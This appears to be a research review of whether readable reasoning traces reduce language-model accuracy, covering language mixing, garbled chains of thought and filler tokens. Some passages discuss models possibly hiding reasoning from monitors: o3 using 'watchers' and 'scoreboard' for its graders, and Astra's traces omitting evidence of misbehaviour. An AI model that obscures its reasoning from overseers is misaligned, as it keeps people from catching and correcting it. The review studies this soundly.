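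Two other methods showed no loss of accuracy. In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025), a weaker model takes over at random points in a solution, and the stronger model earns reward only if the joint solution is right. The test used GSM8K, the same benchmark Kirchner and colleagues used. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the method to long reasoning traces and reports that the stronger model learned to use less jargon and kept its accuracy. This is good evidence that a model can write for a weaker partner on easy mathematics without losing accuracy. It is weaker evidence that others can check the solutions, since a partner that can finish a correct solution may still fail to notice a wrong one.

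Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, trained a model to predict which of two images people would prefer. Half of its main reward was for the right choice, and the other half depended on how much probability a second model gave to the right choice after reading the reasoning trace. Accuracy rose from 67.2% to 67.4% on a standard test and from 72% to 76% on newer images. The second model's score was also a measure of correctness, so the two halves of the reward seldom conflicted. The original model's accuracy also depended little on its traces. It was 73% on the newer images when the researchers replaced the traces with the sentence "I have finished thinking".

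Comparisons between existing models only weakly support a general trade-off. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two small models partial traces from 12 open reasoning models and measured how often the small models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39 across models and test sets. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120B, came 11th of 12 for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking came first and was among the four most accurate. Ranking the 12 models by overall results gives a correlation of only about −0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. The models also differ in size, training data and developer, any of which could affect both accuracy and how they write.

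## What happens to accuracy when a model must reason in one language?

A trace that switches between Chinese and English is hard to follow for anyone who reads only one of them. Keeping to one language is the easiest kind of readability to reward, because a program can check it without evaluating the reasoning. The reported loss of accuracy ranges from nothing measurable to well over ten percentage points. Much of the variation seems to depend on how well the model already reasons in the required language.

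### How models come to mix languages

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model called R1-Zero using only outcome-based reinforcement learning, without first showing it any example traces. The reward covered only right answers and the tags that separate the trace from the answer. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a US mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes combined English and Chinese. DeepSeek suspects that the mixing came from the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages.

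*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) counted language switches in several models' answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in English and in Chinese. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, switched at least once on 77.4% of the Chinese problems, compared with 8.8% for an ordinary chat model of the same family and size. QwQ switched on only 0.6% of the English problems.

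Most of QwQ's switches were short, and only 4.28% of the tokens in its answers to Chinese problems were in the other language. The model often used an English technical term. In one Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, it wrote the English word "undefined", which is less ambiguous than the Chinese alternatives and takes one token instead of two. It also used stock English phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer". Sometimes it got stuck and switched languages entirely, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

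Reinforcement learning seems to encourage models to mix languages when they reason. Li and colleagues examined successive versions of a smaller model during training and found that mixing became more common over time. Attempts that mixed languages also did better than single-language attempts at the same question. Training that rewards correct answers would therefore reinforce mixing, whether or not mixing itself improved accuracy.

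### DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language

For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = number of words in the target language ÷ number of words in the trace

DeepSeek adds the share of the trace that is in the target language to the other rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A right answer with 80% of its trace in the target language earns 1.8 in total, while a wrong answer with its whole trace in that language earns 1. A right answer can never earn less than a wrong one, which was not true of the reward behind Kirchner and colleagues' main results.

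The language reward can still have a strong effect on easy questions. DeepSeek's training method samples 16 attempts at each question and measures how far each attempt's reward is from the group's average, relative to the spread of rewards. If all 16 answers are right, they get the same accuracy reward, so small differences in the language reward decide which attempts become more likely.

The formula measures only one part of readability. A jumbled trace written entirely in English would get the highest possible score, and the formula doesn't distinguish between one long passage in the wrong language and the same number of words scattered throughout the trace.

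DeepSeek tested the language consistency reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that started from the same readable examples as R1. The results are in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version published in *Nature*. Language consistency stayed steady over about 5,000 training steps with the reward and gradually declined without it. Accuracy on AIME was comparable in the two runs, but accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was slightly lower with the reward.

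This is a direct test because only the language consistency reward changed, but DeepSeek published the results as curves without exact figures. The constraint was also mild, since the consistency chart runs only from 0.86 to 1, which means the model kept roughly 86% or more of its words in the target language even without the reward. Preventing that amount of language mixing may reduce accuracy far less than making a model reason in a language it would otherwise avoid.

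### From R1-Zero to R1

The finished R1 beat R1-Zero on many tests, which could suggest that readable traces cost nothing. But R1 went through four stages of training, and most of them changed more than readability:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable traces. These were originally R1-Zero's traces with right answers, which human annotators and a language model rewrote in a conversational, first-person style and translated into the language of the question.
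2. It applied reinforcement learning with the language reward.
3. It fine-tuned the base model again, this time on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning examples, from which DeepSeek had removed wrong answers and traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.
4. It applied reinforcement learning again, with rewards for accuracy, language and, late in the stage, human preferences.

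*DeepSeek-R1* reports test results after each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard science questions. The Codeforces figure is a percentile in programming contests, and the other figures are accuracy in percent.

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
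| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces | 80.4 | 84.5 | 90.5 | 92.1 | 96.3 |

The 19-point drop on AIME at stage 1, which later training reversed, may not have come from making the reasoning readable. The stage 1 model had never been through R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. It was a fresh copy of the base model, fine-tuned on a small set of examples, and DeepSeek attributes the drop to the size of that set.

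R1's later gain on Codeforces could come from the extra training on code, and its lower scores on GPQA and CNMO could come from making its traces more readable or from the many other changes. To isolate the effect of readability, DeepSeek would have had to run the same four stages with the original mixed-language traces and no language reward. In stage 3, the base model reached 78.1% on AIME after fine-tuning on a set made up largely of filtered, mostly single-language traces, so such traces can be good training material.

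It isn't clear that R1 mixes languages less than R1-Zero. Li and colleagues tested both models on Chinese problems and found that R1 switched languages on 27.1% and R1-Zero on 10.9%. They suggest that this may be because they always took each model's most probable next token. But R1 wrote a smaller share of its tokens in the other language, 0.38% against 0.82%. DeepSeek's reward depends on the share of words in the target language, so a model can earn a higher reward while switching languages more often.

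### Restricting the language as the model writes

A more direct test of the value of mixing languages is to prevent it in a trained model. Li and colleagues did this with QwQ-32B-Preview by blocking every token in the unwanted language. When they allowed only Chinese on the Chinese MATH-500 problems, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points (p = 0.0017).

The same restriction raised accuracy on fill-in questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. Li and colleagues think the model reasons better in Chinese on these questions because its training data included so many of them in Chinese, but that it still tends to switch to English.

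They also trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether a switch would help, and used it to block some switches and force others. Compared with no intervention, this raised accuracy by 1.62 points on MATH-500 and 2.92 on the Gaokao questions, averaged over five random splits of the data. These gains are modest and uncertain, with standard deviations of 1.01 and 2.12 points.

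Readable reasoning probably doesn't have to reduce accuracy by the full 5.6 points. Blocking tokens can remove the word the model was about to write, and the model hasn't been trained to continue without it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction itself may lower accuracy. Many Chinese readers would also understand "undefined" or the English name of a theorem, so a rule that allowed technical terms might keep much of the benefit of mixing languages.

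In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a gentler method. They started the trace with a sentence such as "By request, I will start thinking in Spanish", written in the requested language, and let the model continue freely. They tested six models on mathematics and science questions in 11 languages. The table shows results for the two largest models (32 billion parameters each), first with only an instruction to use the language, then with the opening sentence added. MGSM is a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

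| Model | Test | Traces in requested language (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | AIME | 46.3 → 97.9 | 25.5 → 17.0 |
| R1-Distill | GPQA | 42.3 → 96.6 | 40.3 → 33.4 |
| R1-Distill | MGSM | 94.0 → 98.8 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1 | AIME | 32.9 → 95.8 | 44.8 → 29.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | GPQA | 32.8 → 94.7 | 53.6 → 39.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 | MGSM | 83.1 → 98.6 | 75.4 → 71.9 |

Both models lost a lot of accuracy on the hard questions and little or none on the easy ones. This is partly because they already used the requested language most of the time on MGSM, so the opening sentence changed less. The averages also appear to cover every pairing of question language and trace language, including pairings that few users want, such as a German question with a Telugu trace.

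### Training a model to use the reader's language

Training a model on a small set of examples in the required language can also lower its accuracy. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill on 100 or 250 mathematics solutions that GPT-4o-mini had translated into Japanese, Thai or Telugu. With 100 Thai examples, the share of AIME traces in Thai rose from 29.1% to 99.6%, but accuracy fell from 18.6% to 4.6%. With 100 Telugu examples, accuracy fell from 24.3% to 0.2%. With 250 examples, accuracy was still only 8.0% for Thai and 0.8% for Telugu.

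These drops are too large to attribute to the change of language alone. Qi and colleagues did not fine-tune a comparison model on the same solutions in English, so some of the loss could come from the solutions or the training. They also capped every output at 16,392 tokens. Models often need many more tokens to write Thai or Telugu than English, so some traces may have ended before reaching an answer.

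A much larger training effort gave better results. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, trained models called M-Thinker to reason in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. They first fine-tuned R1-Distill models on about 20,000 correct, single-language examples and then used reinforcement learning. The reward was:

- −1 if the trace or answer was in the wrong language, or the format was wrong, even if the answer was right
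- 0 for a wrong answer in the right language
- 1 + *s* for a right answer in the right language, where *s* is a score from 0 to 1

A larger model set *s* by comparing the intermediate results in the trace with those in a correct English trace that the smaller model had written for the same problem. This was meant to carry the smaller model's English reasoning over into the other language.

The next table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version on 374 mathematics problems, averaged over ten languages. Zhang and colleagues' main measure, in the last column, counts an answer only if it is right and the whole response is in the question's language.

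| Training | In the right language (%) | Accuracy (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.6 | 58.6 | 18.0 |
| Right answers only | 18.2 | 65.4 | 12.3 |
| Right answers plus small language bonus | 75.1 | 58.6 | 45.0 |
| M-Thinker, first round | 96.9 | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| M-Thinker, second round | 96.9 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

Zhang and colleagues say that their method almost overcomes the trade-off, since M-Thinker ended up more accurate than the starting model and nearly always used the right language. After the first round of training, however, M-Thinker was 6.6 points less accurate than a model trained only for right answers on the same data. The second round reduced the gap to 1.8 points, but the accuracy-only model didn't get this extra training.

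Their tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter version separate the effects of the two new parts of the reward. These are accuracies in percent after one round:

| | No language requirement | Language requirement |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison with English traces | 50.0 | 35.8 |
| Comparison with English traces | 50.5 | 39.9 |

This is some of the clearest evidence for a trade-off, because the models shared a starting point and a training recipe. The language requirement lowered accuracy by 14.3 points on its own and by 10.6 points when the model was also rewarded for matching its English reasoning. Zhang and colleagues mention that Park and colleagues (2025) also found a large drop in accuracy with a language-consistency reward.

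M-Thinker's traces may be less readable than the consistency figures suggest. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that they often contain Chinese and English words, and prints part of a garbled Thai trace that includes the phrase "up to number less than 2010". M-Thinker's reward relied on a program that identifies the language of a whole passage, and such a program can miss stray foreign words. DeepSeek's word count would have lowered the reward for each stray word. If M-Thinker drew on English and Chinese, reasoning purely in Thai could reduce accuracy more than Zhang and colleagues measured.

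### Which languages lose accuracy

The average tax hides large differences between languages. For the 7-billion-parameter model after one round, Zhang and colleagues' results were:

| Language of the question | Accuracy, right answers only (%) | Accuracy, M-Thinker (%) | Tax (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.6 | 64.0 | −0.4 |
| English | 69.2 | 67.9 | 1.3 |
| Portuguese | 66.8 | 64.5 | 2.4 |
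| Spanish | 64.2 | 60.8 | 3.4 |
| French | 65.7 | 60.6 | 5.2 |
| Arabic | 63.3 | 54.8 | 8.5 |
| Vietnamese | 64.4 | 55.4 | 9.0 |
| Thai | 65.8 | 54.7 | 11.1 |
| Japanese | 66.1 | 53.9 | 12.2 |
| Korean | 65.2 | 52.2 | 12.9 |

The model trained only for right answers already used English for nearly all English questions and Chinese for most Chinese ones, so the language requirement changed little there. For the other eight languages, none of its responses was fully in the language of the question. M-Thinker had to use these languages instead of English, and it lost the most accuracy in those less closely related to English. After the second round, its accuracy in Portuguese, Spanish and French roughly matched that of the model trained only for right answers, but its accuracy in Korean was still about 9 points lower.

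The run with a small language bonus suggests the same cause. That model earned 0.9 for a right answer and 0.1 for using the question's language. It never switched to Korean, and its accuracy on Korean questions was 66.9%, slightly higher than the accuracy-only model's. It switched to Japanese for 91% of Japanese questions, and its accuracy there was only 47.0%, a loss of 19 points. Rewarding correctness more than language therefore does not by itself prevent a large loss. The model would probably have earned more reward on the Japanese questions too if it had stayed in English, which suggests that training settled on a poor compromise.

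These accuracy losses therefore come more from weaker reasoning in some languages than from making traces readable in general. Anyone who knows English can read an English trace for a Japanese question. The losses matter to people who don't know English, and better training in their languages could reduce them.

QwQ lost accuracy when restricted to Chinese, a language it knows well, so unequal ability across languages doesn't explain every result, and some mixing may be useful in itself. Xie and colleagues' *Logic-RL* (2025) concluded instead that mixing harms reasoning. Li and colleagues object that this finding came from a smaller model and a single set of logic puzzles, and their own Gaokao result shows that the effect can change direction even within one model.

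Larger models may lose less accuracy. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the opening sentence reduced accuracy on AIME by about half for the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill and by a third for the 32-billion-parameter version. The smaller of the two Skywork models lost 45% of its accuracy, and the larger lost 34%. The full-size R1, with 671 billion parameters, also reasoned in English when asked to use French, but Qi and colleagues don't report how much accuracy it would lose by switching.

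## Do models reason better in text that people cannot follow?

Some traces contain text that nobody can read, unlike traces that mix Chinese and English, which anyone who knows both languages can read. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" in the middle of a task. If such text helps a model find right answers, making its traces readable will make the model less accurate. The best-known evidence that it helps comes from a 2025 study, but a badly configured server probably produced some of that study's results. The other evidence is mixed, and none of it clearly shows a model reasoning better in text that people can't follow.

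### Garbled reasoning before clear answers

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared the traces of 14 models. For the main test of DeepSeek-R1, Jose took 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, removed the answer options to make them harder, and had the model try each one three times. GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, then gave each trace an illegibility score for how hard it was to follow.

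R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters in their reasoning, then gave a coherent final answer. One R1 trace includes "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". Anthropic's Claude models wrote more readable traces. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less readable traces. Harder questions led to more garbled text.

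Jose also tested whether the garbled text was useful. He cut off QwQ's traces where they became too hard to read and had the model answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%, presumably in relative terms, because even R1 answered only about 37% of these questions correctly.

Cutting a trace can lower accuracy even if the garbled text did not help the model reach the answer. Suppose a model writes "7 boxes of 12 make 84 pencils", then a line of nonsense, then "84 − 45 = 39". A cut at the nonsense also removes the subtraction. Even if nothing useful follows the nonsense, the model may do badly with a partial trace because it has learned to answer after a complete one. In a comment on 1a3orn's post, Jose acknowledged that it is hard to separate the usefulness of odd text from the disruption of removing it. Cutting equally long, readable traces at the same points would give a rough estimate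 of this disruption.

### The same code on another server

R1's weights are public, so many companies run the model on their own servers. Jose used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to these companies, and his requests went to Targon. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had used R1 a great deal and usually found its traces fluent, so he suspected a faulty server. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, he reran Jose's code with a different company, Novita.

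| | Targon (Jose) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Right answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly right answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace in the rerun scored above 5. This fits the result from Emmons and colleagues, whose grader gave R1's traces almost full marks for legibility. With about 300 answers from each company, the 3.9-point gain in right answers could be due to chance, but the 11.5-point drop in wrong answers is less likely to be.

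In Jose's own data, 42 of the 60 garbled traces, those that scored 7 or more, also ended in a wrong answer. On the questions where Targon's traces averaged at least 7, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Those questions were harder than average for both, which agrees with Jose's finding about difficulty, but difficulty doesn't explain the 30-point gap, because both answered the same questions.

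The rerun doesn't show what was wrong with Targon's server, or why the final answers stayed readable when the traces did not. Targon and Novita both appear to have stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision, which counts against Jose's earlier view that the companies returning readable traces were running a compressed version of R1.

Another forum post, *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, also reports a failure to reproduce R1's garbled traces. Regrading Jose's original traces with GPT-4o gave similar scores, so a change in the grader doesn't explain the difference. Targon no longer offered R1, so this second rerun also used Novita and adds little evidence about other servers.

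### What Jose still defends

Jose replied that the rerun was "pretty convincing" and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He said he should have checked which companies were running R1 properly by comparing its accuracy on their servers.

He did not accept that the garbled text was useless, because a model might do better with it than with no text, and better still with readable text. The rerun compares garbled traces with readable ones, so it can't rule this out. nostalgebraist agreed and said he had meant only that the garbled text was worse than readable reasoning. He suspects that the garbled text didn't help at all, but he hasn't tested this.

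Jose also pointed to an experiment with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions. Across all the questions, he found very little correlation between how readable a trace was and whether its answer was right. On many individual questions, readable traces did better or worse than garbled ones, depending on the question. The overall correlation doesn't show an advantage for unreadable text, although opposite effects on different questions could cancel out.

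Finally, he thought that the QwQ results depended less on the server, though he wasn't confident. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* supports him, because it reran QwQ and the traces scored at least as badly as before. The 53% fall therefore can't be dismissed on the same grounds as the R1 results.

However, the QwQ text graded as illegible may have been readable. The same post found that grader models disagreed substantially about the same traces. GPT-4o was much more likely to give a high illegibility score to a trace with at least 100 Chinese characters, yet almost all the foreign-language passages in a random sample made sense in context when translated. GPT-4o also tended to give worse scores to traces with many phrases like "wait" and "hmm", which a model writes when it reconsiders a step.

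These are only correlations, since a trace with a lot of Chinese could be confusing for other reasons too. But if Jose's cuts often fell where QwQ switched to Chinese or began to correct itself, they removed reasoning that a person could have followed. Part of the 53% fall would then come from losing ordinary reasoning, which everyone agrees is useful.

### Shorthand, leftovers or damage

A faulty server may explain R1's garbled text, but it doesn't explain o3's, which researchers found in OpenAI's own tests. 1a3orn lists six possible explanations for odd text, and more than one could be true.

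| Explanation | What the odd text would be | What we should then see |
|---|---|---|
| New language | A more efficient way to reason | Removing it lowers accuracy a lot |
| Spandrel | A useless habit that accompanied successful attempts | Removing it has little or no effect |
| Context refresh | Filler that gets the model out of a repetitive line of thought | It comes in large blocks, and removing it lowers accuracy somewhat |
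| Obfuscation | An attempt to hide reasoning from people | It is more common when people are likely to be checking |
| Natural drift | A change in wording that no reward corrects | Penalising it costs no accuracy |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned ways of responding that interfere with each other | It is more common on unusual questions |

The evidence suggests that o3 was not using odd words to hide its reasoning. The word "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in its traces on science questions as in ordinary text, and 6,943 times as common in its traces from tests of whether it would misbehave. A model trying to hide something should have used the word more in the misbehavior tests.

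A spandrel, in evolutionary biology, is a by-product of some useful trait. The spandrel explanation is plausible because outcome-based reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful trace a little more likely, including words that didn't help. In the discussion of 1a3orn's post, Bronson Schoen, a researcher who has studied o3's traces, quoted Meta's report on one of its coding models. Meta found that gibberish usually earned less reward and became rarer early in training, but could increase later, after some attempts containing gibberish happened to succeed.

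Jose preferred a version of this explanation in the same discussion, before the rerun. He thought that the odd words carried no reasoning themselves but that models had come to depend on them slightly. He expected accuracy to be worse without them, "though not much worse".

The best evidence for something like a private shorthand involves words that look normal. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracked o3's vocabulary through part of its reinforcement learning. Words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" became more common and increasingly referred to whatever was monitoring or grading the model, rather than to something in the task. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this, whereas a misplaced word like "illusions" is easy to spot. A trace can therefore become harder to understand while still looking readable, and a grader like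 Jose's could miss the change. But the study didn't test whether these words made o3 more accurate, and "grader" would seem to work as well as "scoreboard".

### Is drift the price of higher accuracy?

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) argue that models must move away from human language to earn the highest possible reward. They trained copies of three small base models on GSM8K, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with outcome-based reinforcement learning. To measure readability, they gave other small models part of each trace, without the question, and had them guess the answer it would lead to.

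In the table, a negative readability difference means that the traces were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning.

| Model | Accuracy, fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy, reinforcement learning (%) | Readability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32 | 23 | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 24 | 12 | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63 | 79 | 0.02 |

Compared with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning gave Llama and Gemma less readable traces and lower accuracy, while Qwen became more accurate with no loss of readability. None of the three therefore gained accuracy by writing less readable text. When Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy, Llama and Gemma still wrote less readable traces after reinforcement learning, so lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the gap.

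They attribute the difference to how new the task was to each model. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma had to learn new behaviour. Copies of Llama and Gemma from separate reinforcement learning runs were also worse at following each other's traces than fine-tuned copies were. This suggests that each run changed the traces in a different way, which is some evidence against the idea that training leads models towards one more efficient language.

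Their argument for an unavoidable trade-off is mathematical. They define drift as

drift = average over questions *x* of *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*P*(trace, answer | *x*) ‖ *π*(trace, answer | *x*))

where *P* gives the probability of each trace and answer in human text and *π* gives the model's. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two match and grows without limit as the model stops producing things that people write. They prove that, for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward.

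This definition covers answers as well as traces, so a model can drift further from human text just by making fewer mistakes. Suppose people get a question right half the time, and a model writes exactly the traces they would. If the model answers wrongly 1% of the time, its drift on that question is at least 1.6. If it answers wrongly 0.1% of the time, its drift is at least 2.8, even though its traces are just as readable.

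Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that wrote human-like traces would be giving right answers after wrong reasoning, so its words must have changed meaning. But the model could instead write correct reasoning in plain English, which would count as drift because people rarely write it, even if they could easily follow it. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that readable traces reduce accuracy, and Sullivan and Koller haven't yet tested it in experiments.

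### Can weaker models use a stronger model's reasoning?

Grading how a trace reads is one way to measure readability. In their comparison of 12 open models, Roytburg and colleagues instead use a measure they call transfer utility. They take a trace that led to a right answer, show a weaker model the first 2% of its steps, then the first 4%, and so on up to the whole trace. Each time, the weaker model continues to an answer. The main score is the average accuracy over all these points:

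transfer utility = (*μ*<sub>2</sub> + *μ*<sub>4</sub> + … + *μ*<sub>100</sub>) ÷ 50

Here *μ*<sub>x</sub> is the weaker models' accuracy when given the first *x*% of the steps. A trace scores 62% if a weaker model answers correctly from the 40% point onwards, and 12% if it does so only from the 90% point.

The researchers used about 84,000 traces on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. The weaker models were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. In the ranks below, 1 means the most helpful or the shortest traces.

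| Model | Accuracy (%) | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for shortness |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 81 | 11 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76 | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 3 | 11 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 68 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53 | 8 | 2 |
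| QwQ-32B | 51 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 7 | 1 |

Longer traces tended to be more helpful (correlation 0.68), and length predicted helpfulness better than accuracy did. Accuracy had a weak negative correlation with helpfulness, which barely changed after controlling for length (from −0.39 to −0.37). The two gpt-oss models are accurate and write fairly short traces, so they may leave out steps that a weaker model needs. Missing steps are a different problem from garbled text, since a person might find a short trace clear.

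R1 and QwQ, two of the models whose traces Jose found hardest to read, came third and fourth. Their traces can't usually be gibberish if a one-billion-parameter model can use them. However, Roytburg and colleagues used only questions that all the large models answered correctly. These questions were probably easier than Jose's, and the traces for them may contain less garbled text.

A high score could also mean only that the answer appears early in the trace. The researchers checked for this by counting only the parts before the answer first appeared, and the ranking of models stayed much the same.

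They then asked weak models to judge whether whole traces were right or wrong. On mathematics, traces from models with higher transfer utility were easier to check. The weak judges' average score for finding wrong traces (from 0 to 1) was 0.93 for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 0.83 for gpt-oss-120B when a larger model had planted the errors, and 0.80 and 0.47 on the models' own mistakes. The planted errors give the fairer comparison, because the models' own mistakes came from problems of different difficulty. On the science questions, the benefit disappeared after controlling for length, perhaps because the judges didn't know enough science to check the facts.

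### Traces from the newest models

Outsiders can't easily repeat these tests on the leading closed models, because developers usually show only summaries of the models' traces. Some raw text has become public anyway. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a garbled passage from an outside evaluation of GPT-5. They also cite 2026 work by Panfilov and colleagues, who extracted traces from closed models and also found text that people couldn't read.

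In the system card released with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic describes the model's reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. Dense text may be closer to a specialist's notes than to o3's strings of unrelated words. Mythos 5 differs from its predecessors in many other ways, so this description doesn't show that denser reasoning made it more accurate.

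Training may also have affected how readable Claude's traces are. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the models that graded attempts during reinforcement learning had access to the traces of some recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, including Mythos. If those graders scored clear writing higher, training could have made the traces more readable. Claude's fairly clear traces are therefore weak evidence that models stay readable when training rewards only the answer.

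OpenAI's recent results are about monitorability, which is different from readability. OpenAI had earlier called its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In September 2026, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that the company had found a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. According to the model's system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, Astra's traces contain less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. A trace in perfect English would score badly on this measure if it left out the misbehaviour, so the result doesn't show whether Astra's traces have become harder to read.

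## Why might readability cost accuracy?

Researchers have made traces readable by shortening them, rewriting them, restricting their language and rewarding the model when a reader succeeds with them, and the resulting losses of accuracy may have different causes. There are five main explanations. A short, clear trace may give the model too few steps to compute the answer (lost computation). Tidying a trace may remove the false starts that teach a student model to recover from mistakes (lost search). The tidied text may differ too much from what the student would write itself (poor fit). The same text may have to serve as both the model's workspace and an explanation for the reader (two jobs). Finally, a reward for readability may lead training to favor readable traces at the expense of correct answers (competing rewards). These explanations imply different ways to restore the lost accuracy,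 so experiments can partly separate them.

### Lost computation

Every token gives the model another forward pass. If that is why long traces help, the content of the extra tokens shouldn't matter, and padding a short, clear trace with dots should restore the model's accuracy.

Dots do help on some tasks. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small Transformer on 3SUM, a puzzle where the goal is to decide whether a list contains three items whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of ten. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because the last three items give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. With a row of dots before the answer, the model reached 100% accuracy. Without the dots it did badly, even after five times as many training steps. The model can use each dot to add one pair of items, and the next layer can compare all the sums with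 the other items at once.

Dots can't replace a chain of dependent steps, because a dot doesn't write out a result for the next step to use. Pfau and colleagues also found that the model learned to use dots only if its training included worked examples made of independent sums; examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't teach it. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with dots.

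Some newer models gain from meaningless filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put such filler between the question and the answer for two large open models. One task used equations, such as "if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?", mixed with other equations.

| Task | Model | Accuracy without filler (%) | Accuracy with filler (%) |
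|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 72 |
| Recall two facts and add them | DeepSeek V3 | 21 | 24 |
| Recall two facts and add them | Kimi K2 | 27 | 36 |
| Recall a name and give its last letter | DeepSeek V3 | 61 | 70 |
| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31 | 61 |
| Equations | Kimi K2 | 18 | 36 |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, but scrambled sequences did about 10 points worse on the one-fact task. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler lists of animals or fruits cut a model's accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to nearly zero, because the model stopped following the short answer format in its examples. On a separate arithmetic task, no filler had any effect. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains from filler of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice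 questions, mostly for smaller models.

Tests that hold length fixed show that a trace's content usually matters more than its length. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on 1,000 questions, giving it a trace to read before it answered each one. The model was right 98.95% of the time with full traces, 93.70% with traces that had their redundant reflections removed, and 73.60% with traces simply cut to the same shorter length. Length can't explain the 20-point gap between the two shortened versions, although a simple cut may remove the part where the trace states its answer.

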